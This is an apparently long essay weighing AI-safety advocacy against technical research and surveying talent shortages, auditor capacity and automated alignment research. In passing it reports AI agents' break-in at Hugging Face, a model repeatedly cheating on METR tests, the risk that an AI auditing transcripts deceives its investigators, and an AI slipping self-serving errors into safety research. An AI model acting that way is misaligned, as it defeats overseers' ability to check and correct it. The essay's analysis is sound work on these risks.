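The organisers surveyed people attending the summit in February 2026, and 59 agreed to let them publish the answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers have adopted it.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34%, range 5–95% |
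| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | Median 2033, range 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI is 25% likely (48 answers) | Median 2030 |
| More or less effort on people using AI to seize power | +0.78 |
| More or less effort on making the long-term future better | +0.51 |
| More or less effort on takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

The last three rows are averages on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

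Respondents also chose, from a list of 14 sub-fields, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy were chosen most often. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by only 15 percent, or about nine people. If everyone had chosen three at random, 21 percent would have chosen it.

The leaders may have left out technical research because it already has the most people and money, rather than because they think it's unimportant. The question was close to the right one for the engineer, although a field can be short of money without being short of people.

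Critics said the guest list favoured one outlook, common in a few offices linked to effective altruism, and one guessed that this outlook represents about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. Another named five groups with their own views, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the campaign group PauseAI and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. A broader guest list may not have helped technical research, because MIRI and PauseAI both put campaigning first.

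Another complaint was about widely read memos by prominent attendees, which had urged more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. The organisers had recommended some of these memos. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people probably answered the survey before reading them. The complaint applies more to the +0.78 than to the ranking of sub-fields.

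The wording of the questions about risks caused a different problem, because they asked whether to devote more or less to each "on the current margin". Some respondents may have voted to expand everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another, so the −0.14 for misaligned AI is hard to interpret. That figure also combines opposing views, since people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. The choice of sub-fields is less ambiguous because everybody had to leave out most of the list.

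### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe argues in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) that AI governance has too many researchers and too few advocates. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, bases this on his count of 202.5 full-time equivalent governance researchers and 55.75 advocates in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

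He worked from organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He counted anyone with a title like "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and anyone with a title like "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He divided the time of managers and support staff between the two. He left out government employees, field-builders, professors with no post at a policy organisation, and everybody in technical alignment. He also left out the ten people at his own group, which was running out of money, and the 22 at Epoch AI, who mostly study trends in AI. Adding only his own group, as advocates, would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1, while adding only Epoch's staff, as researchers, would raise it to 4.0.

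Researchers do some advocacy too. If each spends a tenth of the week on it and is half as effective as a professional advocate, the ratio is still about 2.8. Green-Lowe kept his list of names private, so his classifications are hard to check, but moderate errors wouldn't change the overall result.

His second argument is that most of the research is too far from any political decision to affect one. He places work on a scale:

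| Steps from a decision | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government | Passing a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Advocacy | Asking a member of Congress to support that law |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing the text of the bill |
| 3 | Commentary | Arguing about which models the bill should cover |
| 4 | Theory | Listing the risks and benefits of openly released models |

A theory paper matters only if somebody uses it to improve a proposal, somebody drafts the proposal, somebody promotes the draft, and a politician acts on it. If each step happens half the time, one paper in sixteen affects a decision. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. A surveyor who makes 1,000 builders slightly more efficient is well worth employing, but one who does the same for only two builders should help build instead.

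Still, a lopsided ratio doesn't prove that the next advocate is worth more than the next researcher. Only one lawyer may address a court, though several others have spent months preparing the case, and a second speaker would add nothing. Suppose that 1 percent more researchers would increase the field's influence by a percent, and 1 percent more advocates would increase it by b percent. One person is a larger share of a smaller group, so

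value of next advocate ÷ value of next researcher = (b ÷ a) × 3.6

If a and b are equal, the next advocate is worth 3.6 times as much as the next researcher. If b is less than 28 percent of a, the next researcher is worth more. The 3.6 comes from the headcount, which doesn't measure a or b.

Green-Lowe's stories from his meetings are better evidence on that point. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a politician's district office asked him for something to explain what a data centre is. Explaining these things takes no new research, so more advocates could probably have achieved a lot in 2025, and he makes a good case against writing more abstract governance papers.

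Green-Lowe left technical research out of his count, and his argument isn't a case against it. When a reader defended technical work, Green-Lowe replied that he had no complaint about it and expected companies to adopt most good safety ideas soon after somebody invented them.

### Whether political will is the bottleneck

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) is much less hopeful about companies. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his views accordingly. He argues that companies already neglect safety measures they know about. When SaferAI rated companies' risk management, Anthropic scored highest, at 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices of all its rivals would have scored 59 percent. Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who once thought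 that fixing misalignment would require brilliant new insights. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will adopt.

Segerie thinks governments don't force companies to do better because the people in charge don't believe there is a problem. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. About 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and he counts roughly three who push for safety even when it does them some harm. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Segerie would like US governance work to have at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three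 times as many.

Some of Segerie's evidence is weaker than it first looked. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader had an AI model check the same submissions and found that 7 percent raised loss of control or something like it. Segerie accepted that his search had been too narrow, but maintained that fewer than 1 percent discussed extinction or anything comparable.

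A more basic objection is that the known best practices may not be good enough. One reader doubted that they would remove most of the risk, and another expected future systems that keep learning after release to make many current tests useless. Segerie grants that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but answers that outside testing and mandatory incident reports would at least reveal when today's methods start to fail. That is a good reason to require them, but it doesn't give us better methods.

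Some estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, which Segerie cites, help to show what the disagreement turns on. Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover at 45 percent if the world makes about as little effort as it does now, and at 19 percent under a strong international agreement that slows development. (Segerie first quoted 7 percent for the agreement and corrected it after Greenblatt revised his view.) Suppose such an agreement is 10 percent likely, which is an invented figure. The overall risk is then

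0.1 × 19% + 0.9 × 45% = 42.4%

Advocates who make the agreement one percentage point more likely lower the risk by 0.26 percentage points. Researchers who find a method that removes a hundredth of the risk, with or without an agreement, lower it by 0.42 points. But if companies would use the method only when an agreement forced them to, the researchers would lower the risk by just 0.02 points, about a fourteenth of what the advocates achieve.

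The choice depends heavily on whether companies will adopt better methods voluntarily. Green-Lowe and Segerie both favour advocacy but disagree about this, probably in large part because some methods burden a company more than others. A company will readily use a cheap technique that makes its product more reliable, but somebody has to insist on one that delays a release.

### The case for technical research

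Technical people can lower that cost. *Building technology to drive AI governance* argues that the obstacles to governing AI are fundamentally technical, so skilled people should build tools that measure what AI systems do and make safety cheaper. For instance, a legislature can order companies to test their models for deception, but the order achieves little if no test reliably detects it. The paper rates this work above moving into policy, and also above pure alignment research, which by itself does little to change companies' incentives. One reader warned that such tools could create only the appearance of accountability if an AI gave a fluent account of its decisions that had no connection with how it made them, and preventing this is also a technical problem.

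Alignment also remains unsolved. No company says it can control a superintelligence, and Segerie notes that little confirmed public information explains why current models behave as well as they do. The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face showed that present methods are imperfect. If governments are unlikely to prevent AGI forever, somebody will eventually have to make it safe, and a treaty that delays it by ten years will help much less if nobody uses that time to do the research. Greenblatt estimates that a 19 percent risk of takeover would remain even under a strong agreement.

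Some people think technical research is the better bet because it faces less opposition. Advocates have to defeat an industry that can raise hundreds of billions of dollars, while a researcher who finds a cheap way to align AI is offering companies something they want, since a disaster would ruin them too.

It is less clear how much the next researcher would add. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) describes two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob studies debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some small results, none of which help solve the hard part, and stays. Over time, the field fills with people like Bob. The story doesn't measure how often this happens, but the danger is real in any field where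 people can publish without making progress on the main problem.

*Even more early-career EAs should try AI safety technical research* (EAs are effective altruists) originally argued for technical careers. In May 2023 its author added a note withdrawing the conclusion, because governance now seemed more tractable and alignment research less so. The note advises most people starting their careers to try governance, unless they have exceptional talent for alignment research or are very well suited to something else. Those exceptions matter because the skills that make a good researcher and a good lobbyist overlap very little. Someone who dreads meeting strangers but is excellent at experiments may have nothing to offer a campaign, so the average value of an advocate is irrelevant to her choice.

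### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's change of strategy

MIRI did the opposite of what technical researchers recommend. MIRI (2025) writes that its main work from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It now mainly tries to alert the public and policymakers to the danger. By the end of 2024, it believed that extinction was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research, according to a passage quoted in *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* (LW is LessWrong).

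MIRI also chose to be blunt, because it thought that many other groups were already giving politicians a diluted message, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that a request as drastic as halting AI development needs the full explanation. Its president, Nate Soares, and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Several members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking.

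When MIRI announced the new strategy in January 2024, one reader wondered whether people hired for their technical ability could do such different work. MIRI has responded partly by recruiting. In late 2025 it had about seven people in communications, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and wanted more writers and people with policy experience. For 2026 it expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. Its research is now mostly on governance, such as how to verify that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model, though it still does a little technical alignment work.

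MIRI set out to raise $6 million at the end of 2025 but later reported receiving $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. It had warned beforehand that supporters of its research might not pay for communications.

MIRI, with two decades of experience, gave up on solving alignment in time, which is some evidence that the problem is very hard. It is weaker evidence about experiments on current models, because MIRI's research was mostly theoretical. The book's success doesn't show that bluntness changes policy. The best sign that it might comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that cold-emailed British legislators. It got 60 meetings, and 20 of the legislators signed a statement that took the risk of extinction seriously. One person using the same approach in Canada persuaded members of several parties to sign, and parliamentary hearings followed. Signing a statement takes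 little effort, but a hearing takes up time that Parliament could have spent on something else, and one more researcher would rarely achieve as much so quickly.

### The Center for AI Policy and the political committees

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed in 2025. In two years, its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. They had drafted a bill requiring developers to have a licence and independent audits, along with more modest bills on topics such as whistleblowers and cybersecurity. Congressional offices accepted the center's changes to their own draft bills three times. A former employee says nobody really knows whether any of this reduced the risk.

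The same former employee attributes the closure both to problems within the group and to how funders treated advocacy. The group had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and two founding members left early. Funders also demanded more of advocacy groups than of research groups, and less than 3 percent of the field's money went to advocacy. Both explanations are plausible, and the first is a useful warning to anybody who thinks advocacy only needs more people.

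A year later, advocates of AI safety had far more money. Much of it went to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already backed one called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to discourage regulation (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner also supports strict federal regulation.

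*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by the November midterms, committees that favoured regulation had outspent the industry's by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Anthropic alone had given $40 million to Public First, which supports candidates from both parties. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attacked Republicans. All eleven candidates they targeted lost. Leading the Future, an industry-backed group, also saw its candidates lose in the three competitive races it chose.

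This does not prove that political spending works, because the Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that wave. Public First's own record suggests the wave was responsible, since its Democrats won and four of the five Republicans whose results Gage lists lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI committees of any kind were defeated. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people said the same of other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Many of these voters may also have been thinking of electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

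The committees' $44.4 million does make Green-Lowe's figures look dated. It is about six times what MIRI spent in all of 2025. But Segerie argues that election spending is aimed at the general public and rarely reaches the officials who write and enforce the rules. Newly elected politicians who campaigned on AI will need people to explain it to them and draft their bills. If so, the money has probably made the next person who can do that work more valuable, and the next person who can only make advertisements less valuable.

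### Backlash and partisanship

A failed research project usually wastes only the time and money spent on it, unless it speeds up dangerous AI. Failed advocacy can leave its cause worse off. To use invented numbers, suppose a campaign has an 80 percent chance of making a good law three percentage points more likely to pass, and a 20 percent chance of causing a backlash that makes it ten points less likely. On average, the campaign helps by 0.4 points. If the chance of a backlash is 25 percent instead, it does harm on average. An advocate's judgement can therefore matter more than how hard she works.

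The best-known example is President Biden's executive order on AI. Safety advocates had promoted some of its ideas, and President Trump repealed it. One of Green-Lowe's readers believed that the order's association with Biden had created lasting Republican opposition to a cause that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was less lasting, because the Republican staff he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. He blamed the opposition on the decision to push for an order that only one party supported, and he advises groups to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties.

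By mid-2026, 39 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, 21 of them Democrats and 18 Republicans. The midterms may make the issue more partisan, because Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. That could help to pass laws if Democrats control Congress, but a bill would still need a Republican president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) also predicts that the party will divide over what to do.

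Defenders of advocacy reply that AI was bound to become a partisan issue anyway. They are probably right, but advocates can still affect how partisan it becomes.

Advocacy may also produce bad laws that are hard to undo. Dean Ball, a policy writer who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, expects hasty rules to entrench mistakes and prefers light regulation. Segerie answers that this danger is small compared with the chance of an AI takeover, which may be about 50 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 2 percent should find Ball's argument much stronger. Richard Ngo worries that alarming people without giving them anything specific to do can lead them to join the race to build AI, as happened with the founding of OpenAI. Segerie partly agrees, but says advocates now have specific requests, such as enforcing Europe's code of practice for AI companies.

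### What each kind of work needs from the other

Some of the most effective advocates came from technical work. A commenter on *I see no meaningful path to impact on safety* gives the examples of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings carry weight because of their AI research. Most researchers will never have that kind of authority, and Bengio and Hinton took decades to earn it, so the hope of gaining it is a poor reason for a newcomer to choose research if she thinks time is short.

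Ordinary research can help advocates much sooner. Segerie shows every group of policymakers he meets the same paper on agentic misalignment, which demonstrates that leading models can act dangerously against people's wishes. He wants more demonstrations like it. He also wants a shared library of safeguards that any company could install, so that politicians can demand them without seeming unreasonable. Research on persuasion is useful too. A policy advocate who replied to him described a trial with about 3,500 people, in which reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did.

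Advocates can help researchers in return. A law that gives outsiders access to companies' models would let them run tests they can't run now, though auditors are scarce and somebody would have to train more.

Because of this dependence, the engineer would still use her technical skills if she worked for the legislator. The office wants her because she can tell whether the test a bill requires exists and whether a company could cheat on it. Most people who know how to get a bill through a committee can't do that, and most researchers with that ability would rather stay in research. If she is merely a good researcher and gets on well with politicians, she would probably do more good in the office, at least while it is drafting the bill. If the research team thinks she is one of the best people it has ever interviewed, she should probably join it.

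One reason for her to try research first is that moving from technical work into policy is probably easier than moving back, since a researcher's skills go out of date quickly. But the legislator needs someone before the drafting starts, and the bill may already be law by the time she has tried research.

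## Which skills are scarcest, and can AI systems supply them?

The engineer is unusual in having three offers. Many people who want to work on AI risk apply repeatedly without getting one, while employers in the field complain that they can't find anyone to hire, and both accounts can be true.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten organisations have one vacancy each and the same 400 people apply to all ten. Every organisation wants someone who can work without close supervision, and only four of the applicants can. The organisations receive 4,000 applications, fill four posts and leave six empty, and 396 people are rejected by all ten. Attracting another thousand beginners would add more applications to read without filling any of the empty posts.

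The pool of candidates shrinks quickly when an employer wants several traits at once. If one applicant in ten has senior experience, one in eight knows the field well and one in five will move to the right city, and these traits are unrelated, only one applicant in 400 has all three. In a field this young, the combination is even rarer, because most people with long careers have spent them elsewhere and so are less likely to know the field well. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reports that organisations looking for senior operations staff mostly find junior people who share their aims and experienced people who don't.

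Employers may also cause some of the shortage. According to Zurek, even the best candidate assessments correlate only moderately with later job performance. Many research fellowships reject more than 97 percent of applicants and still leave places unfilled. Some of the 396 may therefore be capable, and a better selection process would find them more cheaply than a recruitment campaign.

### The shortages, role by role

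Zurek collected everything she could find about hiring in AI safety from roughly the three years up to late April 2026. She had been in the field only four months, and warns that she relied heavily on a few people who publish a lot, mainly Ryan Kidd and others at MATS and the grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. The grades below rate the evidence that a shortage exists, so an important role can have a low grade.

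| Role | Main evidence of a shortage | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced researchers who can mentor | Interviews with hiring managers, and separate research by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety | Fair |
| Research managers | Zurek's impression, without figures | Weak |
| Security specialists | A 2023 survey of 19 experts and a newer count of job advertisements | Fair |
| People with technical and policy skills | Newer data that nobody has published | Weak |
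| Senior operations staff | Five unpublished interviews, other unpublished data and several forum posts | Weak to fair |
| Grantmakers | Accounts by grantmakers, mostly at one funder | Fair |
| Founders and leaders | Anecdotes | Very weak |

John Teichman of MATS, who conducted the interviews with hiring managers, concluded that organisations have too few experienced researchers to supervise beginners, so they hire only beginners who need little supervision. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Zurek expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If half of 2,000 stayed in technical research and each mentor could take on five of them, the field would need 200 mentors, equal to a third of the technical researchers on McAleese's list. One more mentor or research manager would then let five other people do useful work, and Zurek thinks some people planning research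 careers would do more good as research managers.

The case for security specialists used to rest on a survey by Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Before a 2023 meeting, they wrote to 54 AI safety experts, and the 19 who replied ranked information security experts first among the people the field needed. Governance and technical respondents agreed on this, but the organisers already knew all of them, and the answers are three years old. More recently, nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills, though that figure partly reflects which jobs 80,000 Hours chooses to list.

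Small organisations need security too. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) reports that somebody used a stolen key to spend about $600,000 of AI credits belonging to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and that nobody noticed for three weeks. The post is hostile to METR. The shortage of security skills may not last, because AI models are getting very good at security work, and Zurek asks for somebody to forecast how that will affect demand.

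She is least confident about policy. The fullest public account of what governance employers want dates from 2023, when they mostly wanted researchers who could develop their own agenda. The unpublished data suggests that employers instead want experienced political operators and people who combine technical understanding with knowledge of policy. Such people are probably scarce whatever the data shows. Few machine-learning engineers have spent years working in policy. US policy jobs usually require living in Washington and EU ones in Brussels, and some posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

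In operations, an organisation can hire an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field, but the person who runs its research programme usually has to understand the field. Zurek thinks that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially hard to find, and that leaving such a post empty can stop an organisation from growing. If a good head of operations lets the organisation hire four more researchers, much of what those researchers contribute counts as part of the head of operations' own contribution.

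Zurek makes a stronger claim about field-builders, writing that there are almost no pools of experienced ones outside AI safety. One reader found this astounding. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, has recruited and organised people for 130 years and has about four million members, and the labour, religious and voter registration movements also have decades of experience. In reply to a similar objection, Zurek said that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no job title or professional community. That is a search problem, and a headhunter who spent a month calling environmental groups might solve part of it.

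Julian Hazell, formerly of Coefficient Giving, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and that together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $300 million and 45 people, each would be responsible for nearly $7 million a year. People disagree about how much experience the job takes. 80,000 Hours treats it as a role to grow into after becoming an expert, yet Hazell went to Coefficient Giving almost straight from graduate school. A governance grantmaker who also started young told Zurek that advocacy experience matters less than critics suppose, because advocates themselves rarely find out which of their actions worked. If juniors can do the job well, the shortage should be fairly easy to fix, and some funders are growing fast. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled.

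They may have to grow even faster. Zurek expected a stock market listing by Anthropic to bring in far more money than the field was ready to manage, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that the listing has happened.

Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. She suspects there is one, because researchers have more status in the field than managers, so founders get little reward for the extra risk they take. A shortage of leaders would also be hard to see. When a director leaves and no good successor appears, a researcher may take over out of duty, so the post is filled but the organisation is badly run.

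### An employer with money and too few people

METR is an unusually good test of whether the limit is people or money. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article based on a July 2026 visit to METR's office, reports that METR had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that she would like it to be many times larger and that it could raise the money, but that a shortage of suitable people held it back. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, and would be delighted if the whole field grew tenfold.

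Employers who say they can't find good people often mean that they can't find them at the wages they would like to pay. METR's complaint is more credible than most because its pay was so high. In September it advertised a cyberforensics job at between $402,048 and $578,583, according to Ottenheimer. That is above the summer's maximum, though specialist jobs may always have paid more.

Some of the people METR wants to hire can still earn more than half a million dollars elsewhere. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies, but its president, Chris Painter, points out that it can't offer stock. It also takes no money from those companies or their employees, which rules out some wealthy donors. Higher pay would probably attract a few more people, but if they came from other safety organisations, the field would be no larger.

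Evaluation work has been growing faster than the staff who do it. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* reproduces a statement that METR and other evaluators feel "woefully under-resourced". They struggle to build tests fast enough, to read and answer the safety claims that developers publish, and to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. Someone METR would like to hire can do a lot about this, as can someone who gets a few excellent company researchers to consider leaving, but a donation to METR can't do much.

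### Laws that need auditors

Legislators are about to make evaluators scarcer. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a growing consensus among safety-minded lawmakers that organisations independent of both industry and government should audit the companies building the most advanced AI. Illinois passed the first such law in July 2026, but its auditors check only whether companies keep their own promises. A bill still in the Massachusetts legislature would require a yearly compliance audit and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. The federal FRONTIER Act would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough, but it is unlikely to pass before the new Congress sits.

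Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to run a system as strong as the Massachusetts one, and that training them may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whose courses teach some of those skills, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one." Much of what an auditor has to examine is secret, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that interpreting it takes expert judgement, so publishing more documents wouldn't remove the need for experts. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

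One recent investigation gives an idea of the numbers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the equivalent of two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is 27.5 weeks of one person's work on one question at one company. Suppose a full evaluation of catastrophic risk involved five questions of that size, three times a year, at six companies. At 46 working weeks a year,

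27.5 × 5 × 3 × 6 ÷ 46 ≈ 54 people

The five and the six are guesses, and the total of 54 people leaves out the compliance audits and management. Even so, it is about one and a half times METR's whole staff in mid-2026. That number is small by the standards of financial auditing, so a government could close the gap in a few years if it started early, but doing so in the months after a bill passed would be much harder.

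The laws might also increase the supply of auditors. Painter expects that with clear rules, more company employees would be willing to join METR, and the field could then expand very quickly. A specialist who hesitates to leave a company for a precarious nonprofit may be more willing to join a profession that the law requires. Until those people arrive, though, a strict timetable would push auditors towards quick, shallow work, and a company could cite the result as proof of safety. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that the bill she is writing with a colleague has the government do some of the auditing while the outside organisations build up their staff. That seems wiser than requiring audits before there are enough people to do them properly.

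### How much of the work AI can do

AI already does some of an evaluator's job. The agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word). If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, METR's entire staff would have needed about a year to read them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR's investigators used AI instead, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in credits. They were then unsure whether the AI had told them the truth. Ottenheimer adds that OpenAI donated the credits, that they paid for a model that had taken part in the incident, and that METR admits in its report that the team could not have been sure of catching the model if it deceived them. So AI replaced years of reading but created a new task, checking the AI's findings,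 which only a few people know how to do.

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of this acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that assistance. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give overall speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it. But METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

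Progress is much less impressive on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that models are rapidly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations for the same update, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

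The difference comes partly from how developers train the models. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics is due to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when someone chooses a new research direction.

For now, AI is much better at the programming in a research project than at the judgement, but this gap may close as quickly as others have.

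### What becomes valuable when programming is cheap

Suppose a safety experiment takes a researcher 20 hours of programming and 20 hours of judgement, which includes choosing the question, designing the test and deciding what the result means. Then suppose AI cuts the programming to two hours. The table compares a typical researcher with one who is twice as fast at programming and one who is twice as fast at judgement.

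| | Hours per experiment without AI | Hours per experiment with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Typical researcher | 40 | 22 |
| Faster programmer | 30 | 21 |
| Faster judge | 30 | 12 |

Without AI, each of the two faster researchers completes a third more experiments than the typical one. With AI, the faster programmer completes only 5 percent more, while the faster judge completes 83 percent more. The scarce people in Zurek's review, such as mentors and grantmakers, mostly do work that depends on judgment, so faster programming makes them scarcer.

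The typical researcher, meanwhile, speeds up by a factor of 1.8, and even instant programming could only double her output. Kwa, who works at METR, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's enormous increase in code, though he says some of his colleagues disagree. She can exceed this limit somewhat, because fast programming can replace some judgement. Somebody who can run ten experiments in an afternoon doesn't have to think so hard about which one to run. But this approach depends on being able to tell when an experiment has failed, and in research on whether an AI is honest, there is a constant danger that a misleading result will look like a success.

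Beginners may lose most as AI systems take over programming. Suppose a senior researcher used to save 20 hours by giving a junior the programming, and spent five hours supervising. If an AI can do most of that programming, delegating it to a junior would save her only two hours and still take five hours of supervision. Consistent with this, Teichman found in his interviews that recent developments in AI were already shifting demand towards senior people. On the other hand, juniors can now get from an AI much of the help they used to need from a mentor, and those with good judgement can run projects that once needed a small team. Junior posts will probably become fewer and more demanding. That would be reasonable for each employer but bad for the field, because its senior researchers in five years will have to come from today's juniors.

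Work that depends on trust is harder to hand over to AI. An AI can draft a bill or summarise a hundred grant applications, but a legislator wants advice from someone she knows, who will still be there if it turns out badly. A manager may have to persuade two researchers who dislike each other to share a computing cluster. Zurek found that people running fellowships were very sceptical of letting AI assess CVs, except perhaps to reject the most obvious mismatches, even though reading applications seems an ideal job for a language model.

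### Whether AI can do the alignment research

Some people hope AI will end the shortage by doing the safety research itself. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It dissolved the team in May 2024, but the idea remains popular. Bostrom's advice to pause once AGI is possible relies partly on getting help from the new system.

Its supporters have a better case now than they did then. If AI can double the pace of one company's research, similar tools should speed up safety work, much of which consists of ordinary experiments on models. Given AI's recent results in mathematics, theorists working on safety may also soon have more help than they can use. The method doesn't need to succeed all at once, since people would only have to trust today's models enough to help align slightly better ones, which would then help with the next. Checking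 research is also usually easier than producing it. Supporters can also argue that there is no alternative, because a few thousand people can't keep up by hand with companies that have automated their own research.

The sceptics reply that checking is what people are short of. Testing alone can't show that an alignment method works, because the method can pass every available test and still fail on a more capable system. If the AI that produced it has goals of its own, the research may contain mistakes that serve those goals. Even an AI with no such goals may learn to write papers that reviewers like, whether or not the results are right. This is plausible, since METR found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly cheated on complex tests, as 金融界 reports. METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluations out of AI is particularly relevant, because designing evaluations is itself safety research.

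The speed-up also applies to both safety research and the building of dangerous AI. Suppose that, at the old pace, dangerous AI is five years away and the safety research needed for it would take ten. Half of that research will be ready in time. If AI doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI is two and a half years away, and half the research will still be ready. If it doubles the speed of building AI but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, because less of that work has checkable answers, the share falls to 37.5 percent. To finish in time, safety research would have to become four times as fast while the building of AI only doubled in speed, or a company would have to move its AI workers from capabilities to safety before dangerous AI arrived. Automation makes that move possible because a company can reassign a million copies of a model in an afternoon, which it could never do with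 its staff. Whether it would do so while its competitors continued their capabilities work is a political question.

On present evidence, the sceptics are right about the research that matters most. Automated alignment research is a workable plan for experiments with clear results, but other research still depends on people who can tell a good result from a merely plausible one. Supporters could change this conclusion by showing that experienced researchers, in blind reviews, rate an AI's evaluations or research proposals as highly as their colleagues'. That may happen soon, and somebody would need to be ready to use the results.

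The engineer's first offer is from the research team, which wants her to build and run experiments. A few years ago, her programming skill would have been a large part of her contribution. She should ask how much of the building the team's AI agents already do, and who interprets the results. The offer is as good as it ever was if the team expects her to take on interpretation within a year, but the team may not need her for long if it mainly needs more code.

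## Should people recruit and train others instead of doing the work themselves?

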